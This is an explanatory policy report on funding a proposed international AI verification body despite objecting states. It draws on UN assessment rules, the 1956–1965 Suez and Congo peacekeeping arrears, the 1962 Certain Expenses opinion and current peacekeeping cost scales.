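# Paying for international AI verification when some states refuse to contribute

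## How international bodies are paid for, and where AI verification stands

International organisations such as the United Nations cannot levy taxes, so they depend mainly on money from their member states. Many send each member a yearly bill that it has a legal duty to pay, but members do not always pay. In the 1960s the Soviet Union and France refused to contribute to peacekeeping operations they considered unlawful, and the United States has withheld parts of its UN dues since at least the 1980s.

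An AI verification body would face the same problem. Such a body would be an international organisation that checks whether states and companies keep to an agreement on AI development, and none exists yet. In September 2026 a group of national leaders asked UN members to explore the idea, but the governments of the United States and China, where most of the leading AI developers are based, did not join them. A body that starts work despite such opposition will need money every year, perhaps including some from the states that most oppose it.

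### What a verification body would do, and why some states would not want to pay

Suppose a group of states agrees to ban AI training runs (the long computations that produce new models) above a certain size. Each state has a motive to cheat, so each will want proof that the others comply. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, work through how inspectors could provide that proof, with the United States and China in mind as the rivals.

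Proposals for AI verification start with the specialised chips that large training runs need. Every state declares how many it has and where. Inspectors visit the data centres, count the chips and install cameras so that no chip can be removed unnoticed. To show what the chips are doing, the operator keeps a register of their work, and inspectors test it by rerunning some of the declared jobs in a data centre that both sides trust. They then add up the chip-hours (one chip working for one hour) that remain unexplained. If there are too few for a forbidden training run, the site passes. A verification body might also test finished models, but it would have to confirm that the model it tests is the one the developer uses. Staff interviews and whistleblower channels would help with all of these checks.

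Inspectors with physical access could start counting chips at once, because that takes no new technology. But Scher and Thiergart judge that the vast majority of the methods they review need years of research, so the spending would have to begin long before the full system worked. The number of sites also adds to the cost. Developers can spread one training run over many locations, so inspectors may have to watch fairly small data centres, with perhaps 5,000 chips each, as well as the giant ones.

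The most obvious reason for a state to object is that inspectors would enter buildings full of trade secrets and, where governments run their own AI projects, military secrets. Scher and Thiergart expect this to make monitoring politically difficult, and a government that does not want inspectors in its data centres is unlikely to want to pay for them. A state with almost no AI chips might object because its money would go towards checking other countries' industries.

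Other objections are to the body's existence or its price. Michael Kratsios, science adviser to the US president, told a UN Security Council meeting on 23 September 2026 that governments may discuss AI but must not let those talks "drift toward global governance", as the Center on International Cooperation reports in *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). *United Nations Issues* (2025), a Congressional Research Service briefing for the US Congress, describes an older complaint among American policymakers that their country pays more than any other member but has minimal influence on the UN's budget process. A smaller share of the bill might satisfy a government that objects to the price, but no discount will satisfy one that rejects international oversight of AI altogether.

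### Four sources of money

An assessed contribution is a payment that a member of an organisation becomes legally obliged to make when it joins, in an amount the organisation sets. A table called the scale of assessments gives each member's percentage share. The General Assembly, which includes all 193 UN members, revises the scale for the UN's main budget every three years according to each country's capacity to pay. The United States currently owes 22% of that budget, China 20% and Japan 6.9%. The UN's specialised agencies, such as the World Health Organization, control their own budgets. Some use the UN scale and others use their own formulas.

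A voluntary contribution is money that a state or other donor chooses to give and can stop giving. The children's fund UNICEF and the World Food Programme are funded mainly by such contributions. In July 2025 the US Congress cancelled $436.9 million that it had already approved for voluntary contributions to international organisations. The same law cancelled $563 million from the two accounts that pay American assessed contributions, according to the Congressional Research Service. The organisations have no claim to the cancelled voluntary money, but the United States still owes its assessed contributions, and any that it does not pay when due are recorded as arrears. Although an assessment does not guarantee payment, the organisation can press its claim for years, and a later government may decide to settle it.

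International bodies can raise money by charging fees for their services. The World Intellectual Property Organization, the UN agency for patents and trademarks, earns most of its income from applicants seeking to protect their inventions in several countries. An AI verification body could charge developers for testing a model or certifying a data centre. But this income would vary with demand, and a certificate would be worth buying only if a government or customer required it. A body that depends on fees from the companies it inspects also has a reason to treat them leniently.

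An organisation can also charge a party for an inspection whether or not it wants one, as the UN Security Council did with Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War. This looks fair when the state has broken the rules, but it is much harder to defend when the inspections are routine and the state has done nothing wrong. It also works only if somebody can make the state pay. Iraq had lost a war and was under sanctions, and no leading AI power is in that position.

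### Budgets under the UN Charter

Three articles of the UN Charter, the organisation's 1945 founding treaty, govern compulsory payment. Under Article 17, the General Assembly considers and approves the budget, and the "expenses of the Organization shall be borne by the Members" in proportions the Assembly decides. Members must pay regardless of how they voted. The article does not define "expenses", and states have disputed the word's meaning. In 1962 the International Court of Justice advised that it covered peacekeeping operations that some members refused to fund.

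Article 18 gives every member one vote and requires a two-thirds majority of the members "present and voting" on important questions, which expressly include budgetary ones. Abstentions do not count. If all 193 members vote for or against, a budget needs 129 votes and 65 opponents can block it. If 43 abstain, it needs 100 votes and 51 opponents can block it. No state has a veto, and paying more does not give a state more votes. The United States and China together owe 42% of the main budget and have two votes out of 193. In practice the Assembly settles most budget matters by consensus, which probably gives the large payers more influence than the formal rule would.

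Under Article 19, a member loses its vote in the Assembly once its arrears equal or exceed the contributions it owed for the preceding two full years. The Assembly may still let it vote if the failure to pay is due to conditions beyond its control.

This threshold matters much less to a state that refuses a small item than to one that pays nothing. If a member is billed the same amount, B, every year and leaves a fraction w of it unpaid, its arrears grow by wB a year and reach the limit of 2B after 2/w years. That takes two years for a member that pays nothing (w = 1), 20 years for one that refuses a tenth of its bill, and a century for one that refuses a fiftieth. If an AI verification body accounted for only a few per cent of a state's UN dues, the state could refuse that part for decades before Article 19 had any effect on it.

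The Assembly can divide UN expenses among separate budgets. The regular budget covers standing work, such as the secretariat and the meetings of the Assembly and the Security Council. The UN pays for peacekeeping through special accounts, each kept apart from the regular budget for one operation. Peacekeeping has its own financial year, from July to June instead of January to December, and its own scale of assessments, on which the five permanent members of the Security Council pay larger shares than they do to the regular budget. Its budget is also larger, at $5.4 billion for 2025–26, compared with the $3.24 billion that the UN secretary-general proposed for the 2026 regular budget.

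If the Assembly apportions the costs of a special account under Article 17, members owe their shares just as they do for the regular budget. If it asks for donations instead, they owe nothing. A separate account lets the Assembly shift more of the cost to richer or more responsible states without renegotiating the main scale, and a dispute over one operation need not stop everyone else's salaries. But it also lets an objecting state see exactly how much to withhold.

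### Outvoted members, withholders and non-parties

An objecting state, meaning one that opposes a body or its funding, can stand in three different legal positions.

A member state may argue against the budget, lose the vote and still pay. This is ordinary in any organisation that decides by majority. The state agreed when it joined to pay its share of whatever the majority approves, so objecting to a particular item does not change what it owes.

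A member may also withhold one part of its bill while paying the rest. Withholding is a deliberate refusal to pay, which is different from paying late. The United States does both. The Congressional Research Service traces some US arrears to American laws that restrict payments for peacekeeping and for matters related to the Palestinians. It traces others to timing, because the American financial year does not match the UN's and the State Department pays certain dues a year behind. A state that withholds still owes the money. The organisation can record the debt, ask for it every year and, past the Article 19 threshold, take away the state's vote, but it cannot force the state to pay.

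The third position is that of a non-party, a state that has not joined the treaty. Under the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, an agreement creates no obligations for a state outside it unless that state accepts them in writing. The organisation can use compulsion against the outvoted member and the withholder because both consented in advance to a procedure that might go against them. The non-party gave no such consent, so the organisation cannot bill it, and it has no vote to lose. Members can still offer it something in return for a payment, but it is free to decline.

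The way founders set up an AI verification body would determine which of these positions the United States or China occupies. If they write a separate treaty, a state can stay out and pay nothing, or join and later leave, as the United States began to do with the World Health Organization in 2025. If the General Assembly creates the body inside the UN, both countries are already members and would receive a bill even if they voted against creating it.

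The UN route has a large drawback, however, because a body inside the UN could end up with a legal claim on American and Chinese money but no right to inspect anything in either country. The Assembly can bind its members on money, but on most other subjects it can only recommend, so it could not order a state to open its data centres. The Security Council can issue binding orders, but the United States and China can each veto them. A treaty body would have whatever inspection rights its treaty granted, but only on the territory of states that joined.

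### The political position at the end of 2026

On 21 September 2026, Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), which concerns the most capable AI systems. It asks companies to accept mandatory testing before they release a model, and governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. It also asks UN member states to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI capabilities cross certain thresholds. The launch list on the Finnish president's website has signatories from 20 countries and the European Commission. A day later, Stanciuc (2026) counted 21 countries and the Commission in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*. The countries include Germany, Canada, Australia, South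 Africa, Kenya and Singapore.

Støre compared the proposed institution to the International Atomic Energy Agency, the nuclear inspectorate, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). The comparison implies a standing organisation with paid inspectors, but the statement does not specify who would pay them. The statement is not binding and creates no agency, as the Hindustan Times pointed out in *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026).

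The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India did not sign the declaration. The United States, China and Japan are the three largest payers to the UN's regular budget and together owe 48.9% of it. Not signing is weaker than opposing, though. ChannelNews, in *Plus de 20 pays signent une déclaration appelant à une régulation mondiale* (2026), suggested that some of the absent governments would rather lead their own initiative than join another, and reported that Britain's prime minister preferred to work on safety standards through the G20 group of large economies, which Britain chairs in 2027. The Center on International Cooperation describes the American and Chinese statements at the Security Council as coming from opposite positions, so treating the two countries as a single bloc would be a mistake. Only the American government objected at the Council to global governance as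 such.

France produced its own text within weeks. ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026) reports that leaders from Britain and Japan and the US Treasury secretary attended a meeting President Emmanuel Macron convened in November, and that signatories of the resulting declaration agreed to study a dedicated mechanism for international cooperation. The declaration, published by Government.nl as *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), also states that no state, company or international organisation can manage the risks alone. Only six governments signed: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Norway and the Netherlands. Ten AI companies also signed, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*, including Anthropic and OpenAI, although the US government did not. This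 matters for funding because a company can agree to pay a fee even when its home state has not joined.

Votes at the UN are harder to win. On 25 November 2026 a committee of the General Assembly approved a draft resolution on AI governance by 79 votes to 57, over objections from the United States and the European Union, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026). A simple majority is enough in committee, but a budgetary question in the full Assembly needs two-thirds, which would have been at least 91 of the same 136 votes. The count is a poor guide to how states would vote on verification, because the draft dealt with the UN's role in discussions of non-military AI, and the European Union opposed it even though its Commission president had signed the September call. By early December no group of states had set up a verification body, inside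 or outside the UN.

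## The Suez and Congo operations, 1956–1965: compulsory dues in a separate account

In October 1956 Israel, Britain and France attacked Egypt. Britain and France could veto any response by the Security Council, so the Council voted 7 to 2 to call an emergency session of the General Assembly, where no state has a veto. In early November the Assembly created the UN Emergency Force (UNEF) to supervise a ceasefire and the withdrawal of foreign troops. Fifty-seven states voted for it, none voted against and 19 abstained. The force entered Egypt with the government's consent.

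The Assembly created the force before deciding who would pay for it. Secretary-General Dag Hammarskjöld proposed that each country sending troops should cover their pay and equipment, and that the rest should come from outside the normal budget. On 26 November the Assembly opened a special account of $10 million and let Hammarskjöld advance money from the working capital fund, a cash reserve that the UN draws on while it waits for contributions. He told delegates that the account still fell under Article 17, which obliges members to share the UN's expenses. On 21 December the Assembly required all members to share the first $10 million in the same proportions as the regular budget.

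Many members did not pay the compulsory dues. *Dissenting Opinion by Judge Koretsky* (1962), written by the Soviet judge in the court case that later arose from the dispute, traces the shortfall year by year. In 1957, governments that owed about 20% of the total told the secretary-general they would not contribute. By the end of July 1958, the UN had collected only 41.1% of that year's bill, and 62 members had paid nothing towards it.

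Support in the Assembly also weakened, according to the vote counts in Hogg's *Peace-Keeping Costs and Charter Obligations* (1962). In December 1956 members approved the charge by 62 votes to 8, with 7 abstentions. Two years later the vote was 42 to 9, with 27 abstentions. The charge still passed because abstentions do not count towards the two-thirds requirement, but only 54% of the delegations taking part voted for it. In 1959 the Assembly used voluntary contributions to halve the bills of the members with the smallest shares, and the vote recovered to 49 to 9, with 21 abstentions. Koretsky noted that the discount had little effect on payments. Some states did not pay even though they had voted for the charges.

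The Congo operation, usually called ONUC from its French initials, was much more expensive. The Congo became independent from Belgium in June 1960, its army mutinied, and Belgian troops moved in. The Congolese government asked the UN for military help. On 14 July the Security Council authorised it by 8 votes to none, with Britain, France and China abstaining. By September the Council could no longer agree, and an emergency session of the Assembly told the secretary-general to continue the operation.

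For the Congo operation, the Assembly charged members $48.5 million for the rest of 1960 and $100 million for the first ten months of 1961. It again used a separate account and the regular scale of assessments, with discounts of up to 80% for some members. The Assembly had not cited Article 17 directly in the UNEF resolutions, but in its Congo resolution of December 1960 it described the costs as "expenses of the Organization" under that article and declared that members had a binding legal obligation to pay their shares.

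### Who refused, and why

By 1962 the Suez and Congo operations cost about $140 million a year, compared with a regular UN budget of about $82 million. Hogg used UN accounts to identify which members had paid nothing.

| | UNEF | Congo operation |
|---|---|---|
| First authorised by | General Assembly, November 1956 | Security Council, July 1960 |
| Separate account opened | November 1956 | December 1960 |
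| Spending limit in 1962 | $1.625 million a month | $10 million a month |
| Members that had paid nothing by 30 April 1962 | 28 | 63 |
| Their share of the assessments | about 25% | about 43% |

Some of these members were poor or slow to pay, but Koretsky observed that most of the states that abstained from voting on the Congo charges and then didn't pay them were still paying their regular dues. He called this "voting by non-payment".

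The Soviet Union and its allies paid for neither operation. They objected mainly that the wrong part of the UN had acted. They held that only the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto, could take action to keep the peace, and that the Assembly could only discuss and recommend. The Soviet delegation had nevertheless abstained on UNEF rather than voting against it, explaining that Egypt, the victim, had been forced to accept the troops and that the troops might prevent further aggression. In the Congo, the Soviet Union supported most of the Council's resolutions but objected to how the secretary-general carried them out.

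France contributed to UNEF but paid nothing for the Congo operation. It argued that if the Assembly's financial decisions could override national parliaments, the UN would become a supranational power, which the Charter did not allow. When the Assembly approved the first Congo bill, the French delegate abstained and asked members to treat this as a formal reservation about France's share.

Other governments thought that the states responsible for a crisis should pay for the UN operation. For Suez that meant Israel, Britain and France, and for the Congo it meant Belgium, which had paid nothing towards ONUC by April 1962. According to United Nations records, a delegate in the Assembly's budget committee later argued that sharing the cost would encourage aggressors because the whole world would pay for their actions. The principle is reasonable when everyone agrees who the aggressor is, but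 in these cases governments did not agree, and the operations could hardly wait for funding until they did.

In December 1961, as the deficit grew, the Assembly authorised the UN to sell up to $200 million in bonds and repay them from its regular budget over 25 years, with 2% interest. Norway's delegate told the UN budget committee that his country had bought bond number one and taken twice the amount expected of it. In October 1962 the US president signed a law allowing the United States to buy $100 million worth.

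The bonds kept the operations going, but repaying them moved part of the cost into the regular budget, which the objecting states had still been paying. In response, the Soviet Union and France withheld the part of their regular dues that went towards the bonds, so a dispute that had been confined to the separate account spread to the regular budget.

### The question put to the Court

On 20 December 1961 the Assembly asked the International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, for an advisory opinion, which is not binding. Hogg thought that supporters of the request wanted the opinion to encourage members in arrears to pay and to put more pressure on the Soviet Union.

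The Assembly asked the Court whether the spending it had authorised on the two operations was "expenses of the Organization" under Article 17. France proposed an amendment asking the Court to decide first whether the Assembly had followed the Charter in authorising that spending. The Assembly rejected the amendment, and the judges then disagreed about whether they could examine that question.

In *Certain Expenses of the United Nations* (1962), the majority of the International Court of Justice held that the vote on the amendment did not restrict them. They distinguished three questions that Article 17 might raise: what counts as an expense, how the Assembly may divide it, and what members must do when the article requires them to "bear" their shares. They answered only the first, because that was all the Assembly had asked.

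### How the majority reached its answer

Some objectors argued that "expenses" meant the routine costs of running the UN, such as salaries. The majority found no such limit in the text. Article 17 requires the Assembly to approve "the budget" of the UN but to examine the "administrative budgets" of the specialised agencies. If the drafters had wanted to limit the UN's own budget to administration, they could have used the word "administrative" there too. The regular budget had also included operational work from the start. For 1962 it contained $6.4 million for technical programmes in areas such as economic development and drug control. Every year since 1947, the Assembly had provided for unforeseen costs of maintaining peace.

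The remaining argument was that peacekeeping, and therefore its cost, belonged to the Security Council alone. The Court replied that the Charter gives the Council "primary" but not exclusive responsibility for peace. Article 11 requires the Assembly to refer a question to the Council when "action" is necessary, but the majority took "action" to mean coercion, such as the use of force against an aggressor. On this reading, the Assembly may organise a peacekeeping operation if the states concerned consent.

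Koretsky and others also relied on Article 43, under which members were supposed to agree in advance what troops and help they would give the Council. They argued that those agreements should determine who paid, but members had never made any. The majority held that the article did not apply to operations of this kind, and that even if it did, an agreement could leave part of the cost with the UN. It also rejected the idea that the Council was powerless in an emergency until such agreements existed.

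The Court then said that spending counts as an expense only if it serves one of the purposes in Article 1 of the Charter. These are international peace and security; friendly relations; economic, social and humanitarian cooperation; and the coordination of states' efforts towards those ends. The majority acknowledged that these purposes are broad but said they are not unlimited.

The Court presumes that the UN has the power to take an action that appears appropriate to one of its purposes. If the action was within the UN's powers but the wrong organ took it, the majority regarded that as an internal irregularity. The cost could still be an expense of the UN, just as a company may have to honour a contract signed by an agent who exceeded his authority. The majority also justified the presumption on practical grounds, because the Charter contains no procedure for testing the validity of UN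 decisions, and each organ must therefore, at least initially, judge the limits of its own powers.

The separate accounts did not change the result either. Once the UN has incurred an expense, the Assembly can charge it to members on the ordinary scale or a special one, accept donations, or combine these methods. The choice between the regular budget and a special account was a matter of book-keeping with "no legal significance".

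Applying this to UNEF, the majority found that the force promoted a peaceful settlement, operated with Egypt's consent and did not coerce any state. The Assembly had also treated the force's costs as shared expenses from year to year. In the Congo, the Council and the Assembly had repeatedly approved the secretary-general's actions, and the UN's troops had no authority to take military action against a state. The majority therefore concluded that both operations' costs were expenses of the Organization.

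Nine judges supported this conclusion. The five who dissented came from Poland, France, the Soviet Union, Argentina and Peru, none of which had paid anything for the Congo operation by April 1962. But China, Egypt, Greece, Italy and Panama had also paid nothing by then, and their judges voted with the majority. National interest may have influenced some of the judges, but it does not explain the split by itself.

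### The argument that an unlawful operation creates no debt

*Dissenting Opinion of President Winiarski* (1962) argued that only lawful spending can be an expense of the UN. A two-thirds vote proves that the Assembly followed the correct procedure, but not that the Charter permits what the Assembly voted for.

Winiarski, the Court's president, also stressed that neither operation rested on a binding order. The Council and the Assembly had made recommendations, which bind only the states that accept them. He could not see when a state that was free to reject a recommendation became obliged to pay for carrying it out. He also did not think a worthy purpose could make up for the lack of authority. He believed the Charter's drafters had deliberately given up some useful action to preserve the division of powers between the Council and the Assembly.

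Since no tribunal could annul an Assembly resolution, Winiarski thought a loyal member might have no way to protest except refusing to pay. He also rejected the majority's reliance on UN practice. It is hard to find an accepted rule in a practice that most members were not following. For 1960, 35 members had paid their Congo assessments and 64 had not; for the first ten months of 1961, 21 had paid and 78 had not.

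A difficulty with this position is that the UN may already have bought supplies and borrowed money by the time a state shows that an operation was unlawful. Bustamante (1962), in *Dissenting Opinion of Judge Bustamante*, tried to solve this by separating the UN's debts to outsiders from its members' debts to the UN. He believed that a legal defect in the decision to launch an operation also affects the decision to charge for it, but that the UN must still honour its debts to outsiders. Either the states that accepted the operation should cover those debts, or all members should pay and the UN should compensate any objector that later won its case.

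Bustamante complained that the UN had not ruled on the legal objections to the two operations. Until it did, he would not call their costs expenses of the Organization. He did not conclude that the operations were unlawful, and he thought the Assembly had been entitled to step in over Suez because two permanent members of the Council were parties to the conflict.

Koretsky pointed to the Assembly's own hesitation. It had billed members for UNEF year after year without citing Article 17, and in 1961 it described the Congo costs as "essentially different in nature" from regular expenses. This argument is weaker than it looks because, as the majority noted, the same 1961 resolution divided the Congo costs among members "as expenses of the Organization".

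### Fitzmaurice's middle position

Fitzmaurice, the British judge, voted with the majority but thought it had avoided the hardest question, which was why a state should have to pay for a non-binding resolution it had voted against (*Separate Opinion of Judge Sir Gerald Fitzmaurice*, 1962).

Fitzmaurice's answer began with the voting rules. The League of Nations, the UN's predecessor, had required unanimity, and the UN's founders chose majority voting instead. Majority voting would mean little if outvoted states could stop an operation by withholding their money. The biggest payers would in effect have a veto that the Charter never gave them. Fitzmaurice compared the objecting state to a taxpayer, who need not help construct a public building but must contribute to its cost. He also compared it to a club member who votes against buying new premises and must then pay the higher subscription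 or resign. The club comparison is less convincing, because the Charter has no provision for resigning and a state gives up a great deal by leaving the UN.

Fitzmaurice proposed a strong presumption that an expense was valid if the Assembly had approved it by a two-thirds vote after a proper debate. Members would then have to pay, and the UN could adjust the accounts later if the expense was proved invalid. The presumption would not arise if the spending was plainly invalid, and members kept a right to refuse payment, but only as a last resort. He did not accept that a vote alone made spending valid, because the Assembly could then do almost anything, including things outside the UN's functions, by paying for it.

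Fitzmaurice also doubted whether every valid expense binds every member. He was confident that all members must pay for functions the UN has a duty to carry out, including peacekeeping, but unsure whether a state that had voted against an optional activity had to contribute to it. He had similar doubts about resolutions that only provide money, for example as aid. A state that objects to an operation can normally stay out of it and only help pay for it, but if the payment is the whole operation, a supposedly non-binding resolution becomes entirely compulsory. He admitted that the line between essential and optional work is difficult to draw and shifts over time, and he left these questions open.

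### What the Court left undecided

The majority did not rule on whether the Assembly had divided the costs properly or on exactly what each member owed. Hogg inferred that the opinion did not automatically justify taking away a debtor's vote under Article 19, even if its arrears had passed the two-year limit. But he also noted that the majority wrote that apportioning an expense "creates the obligation" of each member to pay its part. He suggested that the judges might have limited the question to attract more votes. Only five of the nine joined the opinion without adding a statement of their own.

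Both sides used this when the Assembly's budget committee discussed the opinion later in 1962. According to United Nations records, Norway's delegate called the opinion very clear and wanted to use it to settle the unpaid bills. An opponent replied, according to a later record, that the dissents and reservations mattered at least as much as the result of the vote.

Norway had the stronger argument on the duty to pay, since the Court's reasoning would make little sense if members could ignore their shares. Fitzmaurice supplied much of what the majority had left out. It was less certain whether failing to pay could affect a member's vote, because a state could accept that the costs were genuine expenses and still dispute whether its own assessment was valid.

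### The Assembly declines to enforce Article 19

The Assembly accepted the Court's opinion in December 1962. At a special session in 1963, it called on members in arrears to pay and invited those with legal or political objections to do so without giving up their positions. The Soviet Union and France still refused to pay.

The two operations were so large that states refusing to pay for them soon reached Article 19's two-year limit. At 1962 spending levels, UNEF and the Congo operation made up about 63% of the combined bill, so a state that refused both would reach the limit in a little over three years. A state that refused only the Congo operation, about 54% of the bill, would reach it in just under four. Actual bills rose and fell, but the estimate is close. The Soviet Union passed the limit in 1964 and France in January 1965.

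The United States insisted that a member over the limit lost its vote automatically. The Soviet Union denied that it owed anything and hinted that it might leave the UN. The Assembly delayed the opening of its annual session until 1 December 1964 while diplomats looked for a compromise. When they found none, members agreed to deal only with matters they could settle without a vote. They chose new members of the Security Council by telling the Assembly's president their preferences in private. In February 1965 Albania forced one recorded vote on whether to continue in this way, and the United States did not object, treating it as a procedural matter. No state lost its vote that session, because the Assembly held almost no votes.

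On 16 August 1965 the American representative, Arthur Goldberg, told the Assembly's peacekeeping committee that the United States still believed Article 19 applied but would accept most members' wish not to enforce it. He added that if other states could make exceptions to their duty to share the UN's costs, the United States reserved the right to do the same when it had strong and compelling reasons. Two weeks later the Assembly agreed not to raise Article 19 over these two operations and to look for voluntary contributions to cover the deficit.

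Goldberg's statement mattered because the United States was then paying about a third of the regular budget. The United States had led the campaign to make the Soviet Union pay, and it now claimed the same right to refuse. The statement did not change the law, since one government cannot amend the Charter by announcing an exception for itself. But later American governments that wanted to withhold money could cite both the Soviet refusal and Goldberg's statement as precedents.

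The members probably had little choice. If they had suspended the Soviet Union's vote, a nuclear power might have left the organisation and still not paid. But their retreat showed that a large state could keep its vote after refusing an assessment and losing in court.

### What the ruling would support for an AI body

If the General Assembly created an AI verification body inside the UN, the 1962 opinion would give the Assembly a good legal basis for charging every member. It could keep the body's money in a separate account without weakening the obligation to pay. The body's supporters would have to connect the spending to a purpose of the UN, which should be easy if the body monitors AI systems that could threaten international security.

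Some of the tasks the Court discussed resemble data-centre inspections more closely than the Congo deployment did. It said that the Assembly may set up subsidiary bodies to investigate, observe and supervise, among other things, provided that the states concerned consent to their use. It also cited a 1961 statement, adopted by a UN working group without opposition, that the regular budget should pay for investigations and observation missions meant to prevent possible aggression. An American or Chinese government that refused to admit inspectors could therefore still owe its share of the cost of inspections elsewhere.

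An objecting state's best argument, drawn from Fitzmaurice, would be that AI verification is an optional activity and that members who vote against it need not pay. The verification body would be in a stronger position if the Assembly had created it to prevent conflict than if it mainly drafted technical standards or trained regulators. Fitzmaurice did allow that civilian work can become essential when a peacekeeping effort depends on it, so the founders could defend some technical work by tying it closely to inspections. But no court has settled how to distinguish essential activities from optional ones.

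Even a sound legal claim would not guarantee payment. The disputed operations cost enough to push the Soviet Union's arrears past the Article 19 limit within a few years, yet in 1964 the Assembly did not act. It would have even less leverage over a state that withheld only the small part of its dues meant for an AI body. The founders should expect the ruling to help them keep unpaid dues recorded as a debt and reassure members that do pay, but they should not rely on money from a determined objector to cover salaries.

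A body created by a separate treaty could not rely on the ruling in the same way. Article 17 covers the expenses of the United Nations, and the Court based its answer on the UN's purposes and on the Assembly's power to divide the UN's costs. A treaty body has its own members and governing assembly, so its costs are not UN expenses, even if all its members belong to the UN. Fitzmaurice's point that joining an organisation means accepting a duty to finance it could apply by analogy to states that joined the treaty, but not to those that stayed out.

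The General Assembly might try to close this gap by voting a grant to the treaty body and charging it to all UN members, but Fitzmaurice doubted that dissenters had to pay when a resolution did nothing except grant money. The founders would do better to write the duty to pay into the treaty itself. They could also adopt Bustamante's suggestion that a member with a legal objection pay first and get its money back if it wins. The treaty would then have to name a tribunal with the power to decide such objections, which the UN Charter never did.

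## How peacekeeping costs are shared out today

After the Assembly gave up on enforcing Article 19 in 1965, UN members still needed a way to divide peacekeeping bills that most of them would accept. The current system starts from each member's share of the regular budget, then gives poorer states a discount and adds the cost of those discounts to the bills of the Security Council's five permanent members: the United States, China, Britain, France and Russia.

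### The regular scale

The calculation starts with gross national income, the total income a country's residents earn in a year. For the 2025 to 2027 scale, set out in the UN General Assembly's *Scale of assessments for the apportionment of the expenses* (2024), UN statisticians converted each country's income into dollars, usually at market exchange rates. They ran the whole calculation twice, first with average income over three years and then over six, and averaged the two results so that one unusual year would not distort a country's bill.

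A country that earns 2% of the members' total income starts with a share of 2%. The United Nations' *Report of the Committee on Contributions* (2024) explains the adjustments that follow. The first is for foreign debt, and it applies only to countries that borrow from the World Bank and have fairly low incomes. The UN assumes that a country repays its debt over eight years, so it subtracts an eighth of the debt from the country's annual income.

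The second adjustment compares a country's income per person with the average for all members, which was about $11,000 for the 2022–24 scale. If a country is below the average, the UN takes the percentage shortfall and cuts the country's share by 80% of that figure. In the UN's example, the average is $5,000 and a country earns $1,000 per person. The country is 80% below the average, so its share falls by 80% of 80%, or 64%, and a starting share of 2% would become 0.72%. Countries above the average make up the difference, except for the United States, whose share is fixed by a ceiling.

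The UN then applies three limits. Every member pays at least 0.001% of the regular budget. The least developed countries, a UN category of very poor states, pay no more than 0.01% each. No member pays more than 22%, a ceiling that only the United States reaches. Most other members pay a little more as a result. Human Rights Watch (2026) puts the 2026 regular budget at $3.45 billion, so the smallest bill is about $34,500 and the American one is about $759 million.

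Members negotiate the ceiling rather than deriving it from income data, and it has fallen from 39.89% in 1946 to a third in 1954, 25% in 1974 and 22% in 2001. The last cut followed years of American underpayment. In 1999 Congress and the Clinton administration agreed to make a lower share one of the conditions for paying some of the US arrears, and the General Assembly lowered the ceiling the next year. The UN General Assembly's *Scale of assessments for the apportionment of the expenses* (2001) provided for a review at the end of 2003, when members could adjust the ceiling again depending on the state of contributions and arrears. They have left it at 22% since. Any future objector could cite the precedent of a large payer that withheld money and obtained a permanent discount.

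Other members still resent the ceiling. When the Assembly's budget committee approved the current scale in December 2024, Egypt's delegate, speaking for the African states, called the ceiling an "aberration" that benefits only one country (United Nations, *Fifth Committee Approves $3.72 Billion Budget for 2025*).

### From four groups to ten levels

In 1963, during the dispute over the Suez and Congo bills, the UN General Assembly adopted principles for sharing the cost of expensive peacekeeping operations. The principles were that rich countries could afford to pay relatively more, that the permanent members of the Security Council had special responsibilities, and that the victims of a conflict might deserve special treatment. Members took another ten years to turn them into a lasting formula.

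The occasion was another war between Israel and its neighbours. In October 1973 the Security Council sent a second UN Emergency Force to the Middle East and approved in advance the principle that all members would share the cost under Article 17. The United Nations (1973) record of the budget committee's debate describes how Brazil, on behalf of 37 states, proposed to divide the first $30 million:

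| Group | Amount | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent members of the Security Council | $18,945,000 | 63.15% |
| Other developed countries | $10,434,000 | 34.78% |
| Developing countries | $606,000 | 2.02% |
| 25 of the poorest countries | $15,000 | 0.05% |

The United Nations' *Implementation of General Assembly resolutions 55/235 and 55/236* (2009) explains that developing countries received an 80% discount on their regular shares, and the poorest countries received 90%. The other developed countries paid their normal shares, and the permanent members of the Security Council covered the amount discounted. The 25 poorest states owed an average of $600 each for six months. Their payments added almost nothing to the force's funding, but charging them preserved the principle that every member pays.

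This time the Soviet Union accepted compulsory payment because the Security Council had created the force. It proposed a different formula with seven income bands, but the permanent members' combined share was still 63.15%. The Soviet delegate disputed which other states deserved a discount, and he particularly wanted Israel to pay more. Cuba and Yemen wanted to exempt countries whose territory was under attack or occupation. The sponsors withdrew both proposals after failing to attract enough support.

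Albania and Libya objected to the United Nations Emergency Force and refused to contribute. China said it was "fundamentally opposed" to sending the force, would bear none of the cost and took no part in the vote. The General Assembly nevertheless approved the formula for sharing the cost by 108 votes to 3, with one abstention, according to the voting record of its *Financing of the United Nations Emergency Force* (1973). Many supporters said they would have preferred the scale used for the regular UN budget and were accepting the formula as a one-off compromise, but the Assembly kept using it until 2001.

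The formula's weakness was that diplomats had negotiated the lists of countries without an agreed income threshold to settle disputes. Portugal complained that its income per person was too low for the developed group and asked to move. The committee rejected the request by 97 votes to 2, and Portugal reserved the right not to pay.

In December 2000, the UN General Assembly set thresholds for sharing peacekeeping costs. Its *Scale of assessments for the apportionment of the expenses of United Nations peacekeeping operations* (2001) replaced the previous four groups of countries with ten levels, most of which depend on how a country's income per person compares with the average for all members.

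| Level | Which members | Discount on the regular share | Examples, 2025–27 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Permanent members of the Security Council | none; they pay a surcharge | United States, China |
| B | All members not in another level | 0% | Japan, Germany |
| C | Five named countries | 7.5% | Singapore, Qatar |
| D | Income below 2 times the average | 20% | none |
| E | Below 1.8 times | 40% | Greece, Slovakia |
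| F | Below 1.6 times | 60% | Hungary, Uruguay |
| G | Below 1.4 times | 70% | Chile, Poland |
| H | Below 1.2 times | 80%, or 70% by choice | Costa Rica, Romania |
| I | Below the average | 80% | Brazil, India |
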